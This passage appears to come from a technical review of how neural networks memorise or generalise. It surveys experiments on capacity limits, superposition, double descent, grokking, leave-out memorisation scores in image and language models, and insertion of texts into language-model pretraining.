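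Ye and colleagues found that unequal frequencies reduce recall, while Zucchet and colleagues found that they can increase it. The first result concerns limited capacity, and the second concerns limited training time. Some repetition of common items helps a network learn how to store facts when training is short, but once the network is full, repeating items it has already stored does not help it store the rest.

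The mixing experiment points mainly to limited capacity. At a ratio of 0.2, the model saw each biography hundreds or thousands of times and still recalled almost none. The threshold also shifted with model size by close to the predicted amount, whereas Zucchet and colleagues found that the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size. The gain from discarding biographies fits both explanations, since having fewer biographies would also shorten a plateau.

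The model had room for the biographies, but storing them would have displaced some of what it had learned about web text and raised its total loss. Unequal frequencies do not by themselves prevent a network from storing rare facts, as Basareh and colleagues showed in experiments with Zipfian frequencies.

The random-sequence experiment is harder to interpret because the rarest sequences had only a few dozen exposures, the loss was still falling when training ended, and larger networks learned faster. With more training, the networks might have memorised some of the sequences beyond the last memorised rank. That rank was proportional to network size, which is consistent with a capacity limit, but faster learning in larger networks could also contribute to this relationship.

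Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, separated the two explanations more cleanly with 32 simple tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task requires the network to compute certain weighted sums of its input, called features. The network first reduces the input to *N* numbers, which all the tasks share, so it has room for only *N* features. Any one of the tasks is easy enough for the network to learn. Huang and colleagues prove that the lowest total loss comes from keeping the *N* features with the highest utility, where

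utility = frequency of the task × contribution of the feature to the task

For example, let task *k* have a frequency proportional to 1/*k*, and let the *j*th feature of every task contribute 1/*j*². The best network with room for 19 features keeps the first feature of the 15 most common tasks, the second feature of the three most common, and the third feature of the most common. It keeps no features of the other 17 tasks because, weighted by frequency, their first features contribute less than these second and third features of the common tasks.

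Trained networks closely matched this prediction. Training ran for 100,000 updates, and running it for up to ten times as long did not lower the loss further, so training time did not limit the small networks in this experiment. Wider networks learned rarer tasks, including one that made up only 0.25% of the data.

Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 updates and then presented all the missed examples in one batch, so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. After each of these batches, a narrow network briefly encoded the task, but updates for common tasks erased almost all of it before the next one. A wide network kept part of what it had learned and added to it each time.

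Width affects forgetting because a task changes the network only to the extent that the network still gets that task wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined update from the common tasks is at most a constant times the square root of their remaining loss. In a wide network, that loss becomes small, the updates weaken, and the features of rare tasks survive. A narrow network never fully learns the common tasks, so their updates continue to change it. A rare feature then lasts only if its utility is higher than that of the least useful common feature in the network. Otherwise, a common feature eventually replaces it.

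The same process could explain why a model can train on a biography thousands of times and retain almost none of it. The model never fully learns web text, so updates from that text keep competing for the capacity that each biography briefly occupies. Huang and colleagues also found evidence of such interference in language models. Because of this interference, the timing of exposures matters as well as their relative frequency. A rare item can be retained less well when the same number of exposures comes in widely separated bursts. In the toy experiment, longer gaps weakened the final trace of the rare task at every width, most of all in the narrowest networks.

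## Experiments on structured data: when learning the pattern replaces storing the items

Most real data, unlike random sequences, follow patterns that a network can learn instead of storing each item. In a simple account of generalisation, a network stores items until it runs out of room and then has to find the pattern. Researchers have tested this account on small networks, where they can vary network size, the data and the length of training separately.

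### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a narrow network divides its room among the patterns in its data. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers called features, which stand for properties that an input may have, such as a floppy ear in a picture of a dog. A feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to restore it:

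*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction that represents feature *i* in the *m*-dimensional hidden layer, and *b* is a list of adjustable constants. The loss is the sum of the squared errors on the features, each multiplied by an importance the researchers choose.

When the features are active nearly all the time, the network represents the *m* most important ones, each in its own dimension, and ignores the rest. When the features are sparse (rarely active), the network represents more than *m* of them in overlapping directions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. For example, five equally important sparse features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon. The overlap makes features interfere with each other, but sparse features are seldom active together, and the ReLU can filter out small amounts of interference.

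The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can represent only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions (+1 and −1). With opposite directions, it restores either feature perfectly when that feature is active alone, but makes errors when both are active. Which option has the lowest expected error depends on the features' relative importance and sparsity. If each feature is active 10% of the time, representing both is best when the second feature is between about 0.06 and 17.5 times as important as the first. If each is active half the time, the range shrinks to between 0.67 and 1.5. Outside these ranges, it is best to drop the less important feature. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt changes between the options in trained networks.

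A feature can also lose its direction by becoming rare. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of the pentagon less frequent, the other four moved towards it and left it less room. Below a certain frequency, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two pairs of opposites. The change was sudden, as it was at the threshold for biographies mixed into web text.

### From storing examples to storing features

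Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on an unlimited supply of new inputs, so there was no fixed set of examples to memorise. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of network on limited datasets. The inputs had 10,000 features, each active with a probability of one in 1,000, so a typical example had about ten active features. The hidden layer had only two dimensions, and training ran for 50,000 updates, each on the whole dataset.

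With few training examples, the hidden vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example, while the directions of the features formed no clear shape. The network had put the examples in superposition instead of the features. Examples suit superposition well because only one is ever present at a time. With many thousands of examples, the examples no longer had directions of their own. Instead, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the rest.

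The arrangement was messy between these two regimes, and the loss on new data rose to a peak before it fell. This is a form of double descent, in which test error rises as the amount of data nears the network's capacity, then falls again beyond it. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, describe a similar peak when the size of the network varies instead. Test error falls as the network grows, rises sharply near the size at which the network can just fit its training data, then falls again. Such a peak does not prove that a network has switched from storing items to learning patterns, because linear regression can produce one too. *Double Descent Demystified* traces the peak in linear regression to three factors and shows that it disappears if any one of them is absent.

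In Henighan and colleagues' networks, the messy regime began at about 700 examples, and features replaced stored examples at about 5,000. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the experiment and found the same regimes, but with these points at about 100 and 20,000. He could not explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, also found double descent with a tenth as many features and with other loss functions.

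Jermyn then tested whether the switch happens because the network runs out of room for examples. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which should make it harder to hold many examples apart. If lack of room caused the switch, stronger weight decay should make it happen with fewer examples, but the switch did not move. Instead, networks trained on data of very different sparsity all switched once each feature had appeared about ten times, which takes about 10,000 examples at the original sparsity. This is probably because a network can tell features apart only after seeing them in several combinations. The networks therefore seem to have switched to learning features when the data contained enough evidence about them, even if they could still have stored the examples. The switch points matched less closely across sparsities in networks with more hidden dimensions, so this may not be the whole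 explanation.

Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network gave that example a direction alongside four features and dropped the fifth feature. A repeated item can therefore displace a general pattern if it is common enough, as the allocation rule predicts.

### Web text beyond capacity

After measuring capacity with random strings, Morris and colleagues trained similar networks on 64-token sequences from FineWeb, a collection of web text. FineWeb had already been deduplicated, but cutting the text to 64 tokens made 1% to 2% of the sequences identical to others, so the researchers removed those too.

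As the dataset grew, the number of bits a network stored about particular sequences rose until the network was nearly full, and then fell. The loss on unseen text rose as the dataset neared the network's capacity and fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded that capacity. The turning point came at about 100,000 sequences, depending on the size of the network. Morris and colleagues suggest, as "one theory", that a network that can no longer store every text separately has to share information between texts, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

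The experiment fits this theory but does not establish it. A larger dataset fills more of the network's capacity, but it also provides more evidence about how English works. Comparing networks of different sizes only partly separates the two effects. The turning point did depend on the ratio of data to capacity, as the theory predicts, but larger networks also memorise faster, which could move the turning point in the same direction.

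Part of the fall in memorisation may also come from using a larger reference model as the baseline. A small network could remember some details of a sequence but still predict it worse overall than the reference model, and the measure would then be zero.

The extraction results do not depend on this baseline. Networks trained on very small datasets completed every training sequence exactly from its first 32 tokens. This completion rate fell as the datasets grew, until it almost matched the rate for 10,000 unseen sequences, so exact completions were no longer evidence of memorisation. Even so, some networks had an extraction rate of zero but still allowed a test based on the loss to identify which sequences had been in the training data, with a score of 0.97 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing).

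A network trained on more text than it could hold stored much more about some sequences than others, unlike with random strings. In a network with 20 million parameters, the sequences with the rarest tokens were typically the most memorised. Of the 20 most memorised sequences, 17 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the collection was mainly English. The network could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from a single token. The collection had no duplicates, so repetition cannot explain why these sequences were memorised most. A more likely reason is that knowledge of English does little to predict them, so storing them lowers the loss more. Updates for English text may also interfere less with what the network has stored about these sequences, because English uses different tokens.

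### The time to memorise and the time to generalise

In grokking, a network gets all its training examples right but fails on new ones until, much later, its accuracy on them suddenly jumps. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains both grokking and double descent as a competition between parts of the network that memorise and parts that generalise.

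Song and Ye timed generalisation and memorisation separately. Their small transformers learned division modulo a prime number *p*, which is arithmetic on a clock with *p* hours. Modulo 7, for example, 3 ÷ 5 = 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which is 3 more than 7. Each network trained on half of all possible problems. The time to generalise is the number of passes through the data before the network gets 99% of the other problems right. The time to memorise is the number of passes before an identical network gets 99% right on random labels that contain the same amount of information.

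If lack of room were what makes networks generalise, any network with room for all the training answers should memorise them first. But many networks with more than enough room generalised without delay. For *p* = 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, which by Song and Ye's estimate would fit in about 55,000 parameters. According to their fitted formulas, however, memorising becomes faster than generalising only at about 240,000 parameters. The formulas are

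time to generalise ∝ *p*^(−0.45) × *P*^(−1.11)

time to memorise ∝ *e*^(15.5*f*)

where *P* is the number of parameters and *f* is the share of the network's capacity that the training answers would fill. Doubling the size of a network halves *f*, which shortens the time to memorise enormously when the network is nearly full but only slightly when it is mostly empty.

Song and Ye compared the network size at which the two measured times cross with the smallest size at which all ten training runs grokked. Across ten primes between 97 and 139, the two sizes increased almost exactly in step, although grokking began in networks about 32% smaller than the crossing size. The crossing size also gave better predictions than capacity alone. The formulas imply that for primes above about 168, generalising is faster at every network size, so no network should grok consistently. But Song and Ye found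 consistent grokking in five cases between 173 and 191, and in none at 193, 197 or 199.

The location of the crossing depends on how one measures memorisation. Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout on. With dropout off, the same networks seemed to memorise 2 to 14 times as fast, which would move the crossing to smaller networks. The gap between the crossing and the onset of grokking also varied with the training settings.

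In this experiment, capacity affects the outcome by changing how quickly a network memorises. A network with twice the capacity needed to store all the answers still memorises them so slowly that it usually learns the rule first.

Training time also matters in diffusion language models, which learn to restore text after some of its tokens have been hidden or replaced. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes such a model trained on Wikipedia text. At first, the loss fell on both training text and new text. Later, the model began to copy passages from its training data, and the loss on new text rose. The training time before copying began grew in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the model had seen each passage roughly the same number of times when copying started. The model generalised before it memorised, the reverse of grokking, and stopping training early would have prevented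 the copying.

Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026), in *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, varied the amount of training data instead. With little data, their models restored damaged training sentences perfectly but failed on unseen ones. As the data grew, the success rates on training and unseen sentences converged, though a larger model needed much more data to reach that point. Either greater capacity or faster memorisation could explain this difference.

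### Small networks that extrapolate and large ones that do not

*Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) argues that there is a direct trade-off between storing facts and learning rules. Barron and White trained small character-level GPT-type networks on every addition and subtraction of two single digits except 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. They also trained networks on 50 statements about capital cities, and on both tasks together. The parameter counts in the table are for the arithmetic task.

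| Parameters | Held-out sums, trained on arithmetic only | Capitals recalled, trained on capitals only | Held-out sums, trained on both | Capitals recalled, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8% | 0 of 40 | 2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 88% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

Only the smallest network solved the held-out problems, and it was also the only one that failed to learn the capitals. Giving all the networks the same weight decay and no dropout did not change this result. The largest network showed no sign of grokking even after 1.5 million updates.

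However, the evidence for a learned rule is weak. The 40 attempts are ten tries at each of four problems, and Barron and White report each network's best test score during training, on a test that includes those problems. When they gave the smallest network numbers up to 19, it solved none of the new additions and 4.75% of the new subtractions. They conclude that the network had learned to fill gaps among single-digit problems but not a general procedure for arithmetic.

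It is also unclear whether the smallest network had too little room to memorise the sums. The answers to the 196 training problems contain about 4 bits each, or about 800 bits in total. That is about 0.55 bits per parameter, less than the 0.785 that Song and Ye measured in their transformers. Something else about the small network, such as how slowly it memorised, may have favoured learning the pattern.

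The joint training is stronger evidence against the idea that limited capacity forces a network to generalise. The second-smallest network could learn all the capitals or all the training sums separately, but when it trained on both, its recall of the capitals fell to 88% and its accuracy on the training sums to 95%. It had apparently run short of capacity, and learning a rule for addition would have freed some, but it solved none of the held-out problems.

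A large network can also memorise and generalise at the same time. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 after replacing some of the training answers with random wrong ones. Once networks were large enough to fit every answer, including the wrong ones, even larger networks did as well or better on new problems. Stronger weight decay raised the size at which this improvement began.

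When 80% of the training answers were wrong, the networks did poorly on new problems, but their weights still contained the correct rule. In a network that has learned modular addition, each neuron's weights rise and fall in a regular wave across the 113 numbers. Liu and Lu kept the strongest wave in each neuron and removed everything else. The filtered network solved nearly all the new problems, while the removed parts mainly reproduced the wrong answers. The rule and the memorised wrong answers therefore shared the same neurons, and the wrong answers masked the rule in the output.

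The networks also learned the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones at the start of training, whereas Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn shared patterns first. Liu and Lu used the whole dataset in every update and argue that wrong answers can then produce a stronger training signal per example. Whether networks learn the pattern or the exceptions first may therefore depend on the training method.

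### One boundary set by speed and another by room

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports that speed and capacity can both matter in the same network, but at different amounts of data. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of *K* sources, each with its own table of probabilities for the next symbol given the current one. A network can memorise the *K* tables and work out from the start of a sequence which one applies, or it can estimate the table from the sequence itself, which also works for sources it has never seen. Memorising gives better predictions for the training sources, because recognising a known table takes fewer symbols than estimating a new one.

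With fewer than about 94 sources, the networks memorised the tables and never learned the general method. With more, they learned the general method first. Gibson and colleagues tested whether learning speed sets this boundary. They slowed the learning of an attention pattern that the general method needs, without changing what the network could represent, and the boundary roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving part of the network the identity of each sequence's source, the boundary rose about tenfold. Both results are as expected if the boundary depends on which solution the network learns faster.

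With between 94 and about 7,000 sources, the networks learned the general method but later replaced it with memorised tables, which lowered the training loss further. This switch took longer with more sources, and extrapolating from a fit to the results implies that it would never happen above about 7,000. Another estimate put this second boundary at about 5,000. In a simplified version of the network, the boundary depended mainly on the width of the vector that identified the source and on the depth of the MLP that turned this vector into predictions. Removing one layer from the MLP lowered the boundary by a factor of ten. These results suggest a limit on how many tables the network can represent and retrieve.

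These results suggest that the claim about full capacity mixes up two effects. A network with plenty of spare capacity can still generalise if it learns the pattern faster than the items. Limited capacity matters later, when it prevents longer training from replacing the pattern with stored items. An experiment that stops early will therefore mostly detect the difference in learning speed, while one that trains for very long will mostly detect the effect of limited capacity. Limited capacity also does not guarantee that training will find the pattern, as Barron and White's results with joint training showed.

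All these networks are tiny compared with modern language models, and most trained on the same data many times. Henighan and colleagues' main network had two hidden dimensions, Barron and White's largest had 10.6 million parameters, and Liu and Lu trained theirs for 200,000 passes through the data. A language model with billions of parameters may train on most of its text only once or a few times, so it has much less opportunity to replace patterns with stored items.

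## Experiments that leave items out: rare and atypical examples

Leave-out experiments measure counterfactual memorisation in real data, by comparing networks that trained on an item with networks that did not.

### Scoring an item by leaving it out

For labelled items such as pictures, Feldman's version of the score is the chance that a network labels the item correctly when trained on it, minus the chance when the item is left out. These chances depend on random features of training, such as the starting weights, so estimating them takes many training runs. With 50,000 pictures left out one at a time, estimating every score to within about 0.1 would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by training each network on a random 70% of the data. Every network then contributes to the score of every item, because each item was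 either in that network's training data or left out.

Suppose 4,000 networks train in this way. About 2,800 of them see a certain photograph of a bee, and 1,200 do not. If 2,744 of the networks that saw the photograph label it correctly, and 216 of the others do, its score is

2,744/2,800 − 216/1,200 = 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.80

with a margin of error of about 0.02. The same 4,000 networks also give a score for every other picture.

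These experiments can also show whether memorising one picture helps with another. The influence of training picture *i* on test picture *j* is the accuracy on *j* of the networks trained with *i*, minus the accuracy on *j* of those trained without it.

### How much image networks gain from memorising

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. Pictures with memorisation scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures scored 0.3 or more, and about 36% of CIFAR-100's scored above 0.25. Memorisation mattered much less for MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

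The researchers then trained networks without the memorised pictures. Leaving out the 32% of ImageNet with scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an equally large random set. The difference is small, partly because the random set also contains about a third of the memorised pictures. The memorised set includes mislabelled pictures too, and removing those should not lower accuracy.

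The influence scores provide stronger evidence that memorisation is useful. Feldman and Zhang searched CIFAR-100 for pairs in which a memorised training picture raised accuracy on a test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 pairs, which included 888 of the 10,000 test pictures. Most of these test pictures (774) depended this strongly on only one training picture. Leaving out the training pictures in these pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, lowered accuracy on the 888 test pictures from 72% to 45%. That drop accounts for nearly all of the 2.5 percentage points lost on the whole test set. The memorised pictures therefore helped almost only with the few new pictures that resembled them, as Feldman's theory of rare subtypes assumes.

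Part of this benefit comes from how the collections were put together. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those were similar pictures from different series.

### Valid exceptions and wrong labels

A high score can belong to a valid but atypical picture or to a mislabelled one, because in both cases the rest of the data points to a different label. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) gives the example of a cat that looks like a frog. Networks that have not seen this picture will tend to classify it as a frog, so they have to memorise it to get it right. If an ordinary picture of a cat is mislabelled "frog", networks that have not seen it will classify it as a cat, which counts as an error, so they have to memorise this label too.

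Remembering the frog-like cat can help a network recognise other frog-like cats. Remembering the false label has no such benefit and may cause errors on similar pictures. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) say that more data can reduce uncertainty about atypical items but not about noisy ones. With enough pictures of frog-like cats, a network would no longer need to memorise any one of them.

Examples with wrong labels can have higher memorisation scores on average than correctly labelled ones. *Captured by Captions* (2025) studied CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, and compared a model trained on certain pairs with one that was not. Pairs with a wrong caption had an average memorisation score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the others, so the most memorised examples are not necessarily the most useful.

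### Training that suppresses memorisation

Feldman and Zhang's networks had ample capacity. The labels of CIFAR-100 contain about 332,000 bits, and the last layer of their network alone has more than 200,000 parameters. Their results show which items a network memorises when it has enough capacity, but not which it would leave out if it had too little. Other researchers have restricted memorisation directly, without making the network smaller.

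In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training picture a second label chosen at random, with 100,000 possible labels for ImageNet. They added an output layer to predict this label from the network's final internal representation of the picture. Because the label is unrelated to the picture's content, the layer can predict it only if the representation contains details that distinguish the picture from most others. In ordinary training on ImageNet, the layer eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels. Becker and colleagues then added a regulariser, a penalty that trains the rest of the network to make this prediction fail.

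The effect depended on how much data each class had:

| Training data | Effect of suppressing memorisation on test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, about 1,300 pictures per class | Rose by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5% |
| Small random subsets of ImageNet | No improvement |
| CIFAR-100, 500 pictures per class | Fell |
| ImageNet-LT, classes with fewer than about 80 pictures | The network failed to learn these classes |
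| ImageNet-LT, larger classes | Rose for some and not for others |
| ImageNet with some false labels added | Rose substantially |

ImageNet-LT is a version of ImageNet in which many classes have few training pictures, while the test set is unchanged. The results on ImageNet-LT are consistent with Feldman's argument that a learner needs to memorise when examples are scarce. When 10% of the labels were false, the penalty made the network fit fewer of them, while its accuracy on pictures with correct labels stayed high, which is also consistent with his argument.

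The figure of 80 pictures is specific to this experiment. Suppressing memorisation also hurt accuracy on CIFAR-100, where every class has 500 pictures, although near-duplicates between its training and test sets explain part of that loss. The penalty may also remove more than memorised detail. It could discourage the network from representing a small class at all, because knowing that a picture belongs to a class of 20 narrows its random label down to at most 20 of the 100,000 possibilities. And when Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to the last layer only, the early layers carried more information about individual pictures than before.

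Differentially private training restricts memorisation in another way. The standard method caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update. When many examples share a pattern, their gradients still add up to more than the noise, but the noise can outweigh the gradient of a single unusual example.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested the effect on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ranked test pictures by how much each added to the variation within its class. With ordinary training, accuracy was nearly the same for the most and least unusual pictures, but with private training it was clearly lower for the most unusual ones. These measurements matter because the theorem in the same work compares upper bounds on the errors, and a gap between the bounds does not guarantee a gap between the errors. However, the ranking picks out pictures that look unusual, which need not belong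 to rare subtypes.

Comparing networks of different sizes tests the effect of capacity more directly. In *Captured by Captions*, the larger of two CLIP models had a slightly higher average memorisation score, 0.457 compared with 0.438. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) applied Feldman's score to image classifiers of different sizes. They found that distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one, tends to reduce memorisation while improving accuracy on new pictures. The reduction was mostly in examples whose scores rise with network size. A small network can therefore memorise fewer examples and still become more accurate if it learns from a better source than the original labels.

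### Which documents language models memorise

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues applied the method to language models of about 112 million parameters, scoring each by the share of tokens it predicted correctly. They used three collections of about 2.1 million documents each (news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia) and trained every model for 60 passes over its training data.

Unconventional text had the highest scores. Among the news articles, a press release in capital letters scored 0.65 and a soup recipe 0.58. Text in several languages and text from tables also scored high. Reports of particular events, such as an article about a suspended student (0.28), often came next. Articles written from a template scored lowest. Two notices about stock options, identical except for the company and the figures, both scored about 0.036. Morris and colleagues also found that text with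 rare tokens was the most memorised, although they measured memorisation in stored bits.

The most difficult documents also had low scores, because even the models that trained on them predicted them poorly. Some of these documents were badly formatted or in a foreign language. Documents of medium difficulty had the highest scores. A low score can therefore mean either that a model can predict the document without having seen it or that training on it did not help much.

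Most of the news articles were memorised only weakly. Over 60 passes, 99.5% of them scored above 0.1 at some point, but only 15% ever scored above 0.2.

Memorised documents helped with new text mainly when the new text was nearly the same. The pairs with the highest influence were articles that differed only in superficial ways, such as punctuation. In one weaker pair, where both articles reported the same recall of turkey meat, the training article scored 0.21 for memorisation but raised accuracy on the other by less than 4 percentage points. Documents with memorisation scores above 0.4 tended to have less influence than those with somewhat lower scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these high-scoring documents are low-quality text that a model can learn only by memorising and that contains little that helps with other text. Larger models might make better use of memorised text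 by connecting documents that say the same thing in different words.

### Why extraction ranks items differently

Extraction tests find repeated text most often, but leave-out scores are highest for text without close copies, because removing one copy of a repeated text leaves all the others in the training data.

Suppose a text has *k* copies, and each network trains on a random share *r* of the data. Assume that a single copy is enough to raise accuracy on the text from *a* to *b*, and that further copies add nothing. Networks that saw the chosen copy have accuracy *b*. The others have accuracy *a* only if they missed all the remaining *k* − 1 copies as well, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)^(*k*−1). The score of the chosen copy is therefore

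(*b* − *a*) × (1 − *r*)^(*k*−1)

The boathouse notice had a score of 0.40 when it appeared once. If each network trains on a quarter of the data, the score falls to 0.30 with two copies and 0.03 with ten. But a model trained on the full collection would be more likely to reproduce the notice if there were ten copies than if there were only one. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in about 38,000 real news articles with near-duplicates, where the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the score was −0.39.

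Other training text can also teach a model to predict an example that was left out. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "good morning", which a model can predict from context and general knowledge of the language.

High leave-out scores for rare items are consistent with the allocation rule, under which a network stores common items first. The rule concerns the total amount a network stores about an item, whereas the score measures how much the network's performance depends on one copy. A network could store a famous speech completely, yet each copy would score close to zero because the other copies remain in the training data. The two measures can also agree, since a text that appears only once may have a high score and be extractable.

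*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in models that generate images. It measures memorisation using the generated images, much as extraction tests use generated text, so its result does not necessarily conflict with Feldman and Zhang's.

Becker and colleagues make a related criticism of the leave-out score. They regard it as a measure of how well a network generalises to an item from the rest of the data. Two nearly identical but unusual pictures could both have low scores even if a network had memorised both. In CIFAR-100, the correlation between Feldman and Zhang's scores and the accuracy of the random-label layer on the same pictures was only 0.08. Both measures are fairly stable when researchers repeat them, so noise is unlikely to explain the low correlation. A network can store enough detail to recognise a picture even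 when it could have worked out the true label from the rest of the data.

### Cost, shortcuts and training recipes

Leave-out experiments require a lot of computation. One pass through ImageNet took Feldman and Zhang about half an hour on eight graphics processors. They trained 2,000 networks for 100 passes each, which comes to about 800,000 processor-hours.

Methods that need less computation can miss what the full experiment finds. Feldman and Zhang tried training most of the network once on all the data and retraining only its last layer on random subsets. This made training 720 times faster, but only 38 pictures in CIFAR-100 scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 in the full experiment. The earlier layers had already been trained on the left-out pictures and had learned to represent them like others of their class. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) leaves out only the hardest 5% of training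 examples and assumes that the rest contribute little to the differences it studies.

Ren and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the internal activations of a single trained network and recorded how much noise it took to make the prediction for a picture unstable. Pictures with high leave-out scores generally needed less noise. But Lukasik and colleagues found that various substitutes for the score failed to reproduce its main trends across network sizes. A substitute can therefore rank pictures well within one network and still be misleading about the effect of capacity.

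The scores also depend on how the networks were trained. Four different image networks largely agreed on which pictures in CIFAR-100 were memorised, and they disagreed most when their accuracies differed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* reports that scores for how difficult an example is, a stand-in for memorisation, vary most between network designs when the example is highly atypical. Training on subsets also raises the scores, because each network sees fewer examples similar to the one left out. Because the scores are averages over many networks, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci and Meister, 2024) instead estimates memorisation in a single model from its behaviour on a small set of texts during training.

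For language models, the largest uncertainty is how many times the model trains on each example. Zhang and colleagues found that memorisation grew at every stage of training they examined, up to 60 passes. Large language models train on much of their text only once or a few times, so they may memorise a rare document far less strongly than these scores suggest.

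## Experiments that insert text into pretraining: repetition, dilution and timing

Leave-out experiments take hundreds of training runs, which is too many for large language models, but an insertion experiment needs only a few. Researchers add texts that are not already in the training data, each a chosen number of times, and then test what the trained model has learned from them. The rest of pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is unchanged.

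### Why chance should decide the number of copies

In an ordinary text collection, how often a passage is repeated depends on its type. Software licences and website menus appear very often and are also simple and predictable. If a model reproduces a licence, the cause may be the repetition or the simplicity, and counting copies cannot separate the two.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, randomly assigned each of their texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. The texts in each group are therefore equally simple on average, so a clear difference in how well the model predicts them must come from the number of copies. The group with zero copies shows how well the model can predict such texts without having trained on them.

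### What a single exposure leaves behind

Earlier insertion experiments were shorter and started from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, used checkpoints of Pythia, a family of models with public training data. From each checkpoint, they trained two models on the same data in the same order, but replaced a little of one model's text with new sequences. Comparing the two models gives an approximate leave-out score for a single training run.

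The new sequences were 256 tokens long and came from web pages published after the cutoff date of Pythia's data. In one test, each sequence appeared only in the first of 200 updates. The researchers gave the model openings from the sequence and recorded the longest stretch it continued word for word. This length peaked 25 to 100 updates after the exposure, probably because the training method carries part of each gradient into later updates. With 128 sequences per update, a 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced only about 12 tokens at the peak. The length fell with more sequences per update, and Pythia's original training used 1,024. A model of this size is therefore very unlikely to reproduce an arbitrary text after one exposure.

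Models sometimes complete passages that seem to occur only once in their training data. Huang, Yang and Potts took the passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter model could complete in a sample of its training data and examined the rarest 6%. Of these, 54% followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and 21% were variants of other passages with different spacing, punctuation or wording. Another 17% were regular patterns such as number sequences, and 8% combined common phrases. In each case, either the count had missed some copies or a checkpoint from before the model saw the passage could already produce it.

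With repeated exposures, later checkpoints memorised longer stretches of text than earlier ones, and a model with 2.8 billion parameters memorised longer stretches after 20 exposures than one with 160 million did after 40. This may be partly because a better model has less to store. When the researchers replaced the model's internal vectors for single tokens of the prompt with vectors from unrelated text, some tokens of the memorised passage changed, but others stayed the same whichever vector they replaced. The model apparently produced the unchanged tokens from its general knowledge of language.

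Shuffling the tokens of a sequence usually made it harder for the models to reproduce. A model can still store more information about a shuffled sequence while reproducing less of it, because the shuffled sequence contains many more bits than ordinary prose. The probability that the models gave to memorised shuffled sequences also rose faster during training. The result can therefore be consistent with Morris and colleagues' finding that the most memorised web texts were those with rare tokens, because they measured memorisation in stored bits.

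### How the trace fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed such traces update by update. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into the training of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 updates apart, with either the same wording or new wording each time. They tracked the log probability each model gave to key phrases.

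This value rose after each exposure and then fell, but it did not fall all the way back before the next one, so the gains accumulated. After the last exposure, the share of the total gain that remained followed the formula

share left after *t*₂ updates ≈ share left after *t*₁ updates − *a* × log(*t*₂/*t*₁)

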